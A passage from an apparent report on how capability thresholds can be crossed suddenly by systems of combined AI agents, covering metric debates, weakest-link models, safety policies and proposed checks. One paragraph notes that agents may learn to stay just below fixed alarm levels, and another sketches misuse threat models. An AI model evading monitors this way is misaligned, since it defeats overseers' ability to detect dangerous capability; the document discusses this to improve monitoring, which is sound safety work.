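A dispute about individual language models bears on all of these jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing measures such as exact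 match show sharp jumps, while the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text rises smoothly with scale.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the effect with a metric of the form $x^n$, measured at only a few points. The chain model has the same form. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, a per-digit accuracy of 50% gives a score of 0.1%, 70% gives 3% and 90% gives 35%. Someone who tested three models with these accuracies would see two scores near zero and then what looks like a sudden ability.

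Later work disputes that a smoother metric always removes the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, relates performance to pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that some abilities appear once the loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics don't remove that point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and lists modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where they remain.

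Du and colleagues also point out that a smooth metric can improve when a model has learned nothing useful. One example is the Brier score, a measure of error for which lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a 25% chance scores 0.75, but neither model has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tracked only the Brier score would mistake this improvement for progress towards an ability that the model might never gain.

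For the chain model, the objection that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric is largely right. The per-step error rate improves smoothly even when completions seem to appear suddenly, so developers should measure it. But the jump in completions is also real. A hacker who gets through 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network, so a threshold has to be based on what the system can finish.

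The objection is much weaker against the replacement jump. Rescaling the system's score would give no warning, because any function of a score that stays at 20 is also constant. A developer who averaged the scores of the five parts instead would see a mild rise from 70 to 83 when the replacement arrives, but couldn't tell from the average that this change would lift the system from 20 to 75. A new part causes the jump, so a smoother measure of the old parts won't make the jump gradual.

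### Slow benefits and fast harms

Weak links are usually a reason to expect AI to change things slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes one of Charles Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 would give this figure, because making half of the inputs unlimited would then multiply output by $0.5^{-1/4} \approx 1.19$.

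But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the same weak links may speed up the risks. People have to improve nearly all of a chain's links to make it stronger, while an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. In Jones's example, a bad actor could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab, even though that AI would be far from able to run the whole economy.

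A simple calculation shows the asymmetry. Suppose a service depends on 20 links, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each. The chance of breaking at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The service follows the weakest-link model, but its attacker faces a coverage problem, in which any one success is enough.

The argument is weaker when the attack is itself a chain of steps, as on the cyber ranges, because weak links then protect the target too. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the links most likely to break. Whether harm comes faster than benefit depends on how many steps the harm needs, how quickly defenders act, and how many people have access. Jones's lecture slides suggest that the world has managed nuclear weapons because they are so rare.

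If one narrow skill is enough to cause serious harm, a system can cross a threshold long before AI has much effect on growth or employment. Modest economic effects are therefore poor evidence that dangerous capabilities are far away.

### How safety frameworks treat combined systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, goes partly beyond tests of single models. Its thresholds refer to "AI systems", which could include a group of agents. One threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on what a well-resourced team could accomplish using the model, so people count as parts of the system.

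Most of the evidence the policy calls for is about single models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with evaluations of each model it covers. It also promises extra analysis between reports if it deploys a significantly more capable model or has an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Because both conditions concern individual models, a new orchestrator, a new tool or a partnership with another company's agents would not trigger the extra analysis.

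If the error rate keeps halving every 3.6 months, a system that finishes a dangerous task 10% of the time at the time of one report could finish it 48% of the time six months later. The extra analyses would detect this increase if it came from a new model, but perhaps not if it came from a better way of combining old ones.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research depends less on any one model. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A capable enough combination of agents would meet the second test however they divided the work. But a developer would get no warning if it waited to observe the doubling, so the policy also lets Anthropic act when it expects one.

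Anthropic has already used that option. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company determined, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, that it had met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that the model itself did not meet the threshold, but was uncertain about this. This shows that a judgement about the whole research process can come before a positive result for any one model. It isn't evidence of a jump from combining agents, since the filing concerns future models.

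Leaving a safety margin between the tested model and the threshold can also give warning. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy change log that an earlier version of the policy mentioned a sixfold margin in scale, but that by October 2024 its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models. A margin in scale would not protect against a replacement jump, because a user can connect a better tool without making the model larger.

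### Signs of a patchwork AGI

If general intelligence first appears in a network of agents from many companies, no developer may be able to test the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues think such a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival. They would recognise it by whether the network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive abilities to count as general.

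They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions of agents can do. This would work well where capability grows gradually, as in a chain, where success on harder tasks rises each time the error rate halves. But it would give no warning of a replacement jump, because the best coalition would stay at 20 until somebody supplied the missing part.

Another proposed sign is the rate at which new collaborations produce new capabilities. Each new collaboration may supply a missing component, so a rising rate is a reason to test more often. However, observers can count new capabilities only after they appear.

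Tomašev and colleagues also propose watching the graph of interactions for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. Such a group could form before it accomplishes anything remarkable. But frequent communication is weak evidence of capability, since the hybrid teams that Kim and colleagues tested on PlanCraft exchanged many messages and did much worse than a single agent. The evidence would be stronger if the group also showed a sudden rise in problem-solving and a growing share of resources, a combination that Tomašev and colleagues single out for monitoring.

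Monitoring of this kind is also difficult in practice because operators can delete agents, copy them or restart them under new names, which makes a stable group hard to follow. Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed alarm level, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the measures and keeping some of them hidden. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a system for governing economies of agents, but acknowledges that the system monitors individual agents and pairs without searching the whole network for an emerging core.

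### Checks that would give more warning

When a chain of steps rarely succeeds from start to finish, counting completed runs provides too little information. Developers can get earlier warning by logging the success rate of every step, including steps they can reach only by starting a run partway through. They should also log retries and hand-overs.

To find a hidden replacement jump, testers can have a human expert do the weakest part's step, or give the agents the correct result and let them continue. In the example without C, a perfect calculation would raise the system from 22% to 73%, which is the most that could be gained if a user connected a better calculator. Testers should also replace parts in pairs, because when two parts are equally weak, replacing only one may not reveal the jump. A system with five parts needs 15 such tests, five for single parts and ten for pairs. One with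 32 parts needs 528, so testers of longer tasks would have to concentrate on the parts with the lowest scores.

Developers also need to compare coalitions with their best member. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group result that exceeds the best result of any member working alone:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x),$$

where $f_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s result on task $x$ and $\mathcal{I}$ describes how the agents interact. The best member should get as much computation as the group. For A, B and C, the fair comparison for the team's 66% is at least the 19% chance that one of three separate attempts succeeds, and not only B's 8%.

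Nobody can test every group of agents, since ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. A table of each agent's score on each step narrows the search. Multiplying the best scores for each step gives an estimate for the whole pool with perfect routing and hand-overs, but without retries. If that estimate is far below the threshold, and would stay there even if the weakest part improved, testing most of the groups can wait. If it is close, the developer should build the best team and test it from start to finish.

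The success rate that triggers an alarm should depend on how long safeguards take to prepare. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, the error rate per step halves every 3.6 months, and the developer needs six months to prepare. The alarm then has to go off at about 11%, and the developer needs 26 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. A developer who needs a year has to act at about 0.09%. Because a 95% chance of seeing a success would then take more than 3,000 runs, a warning that early has to come from the records of individual steps.
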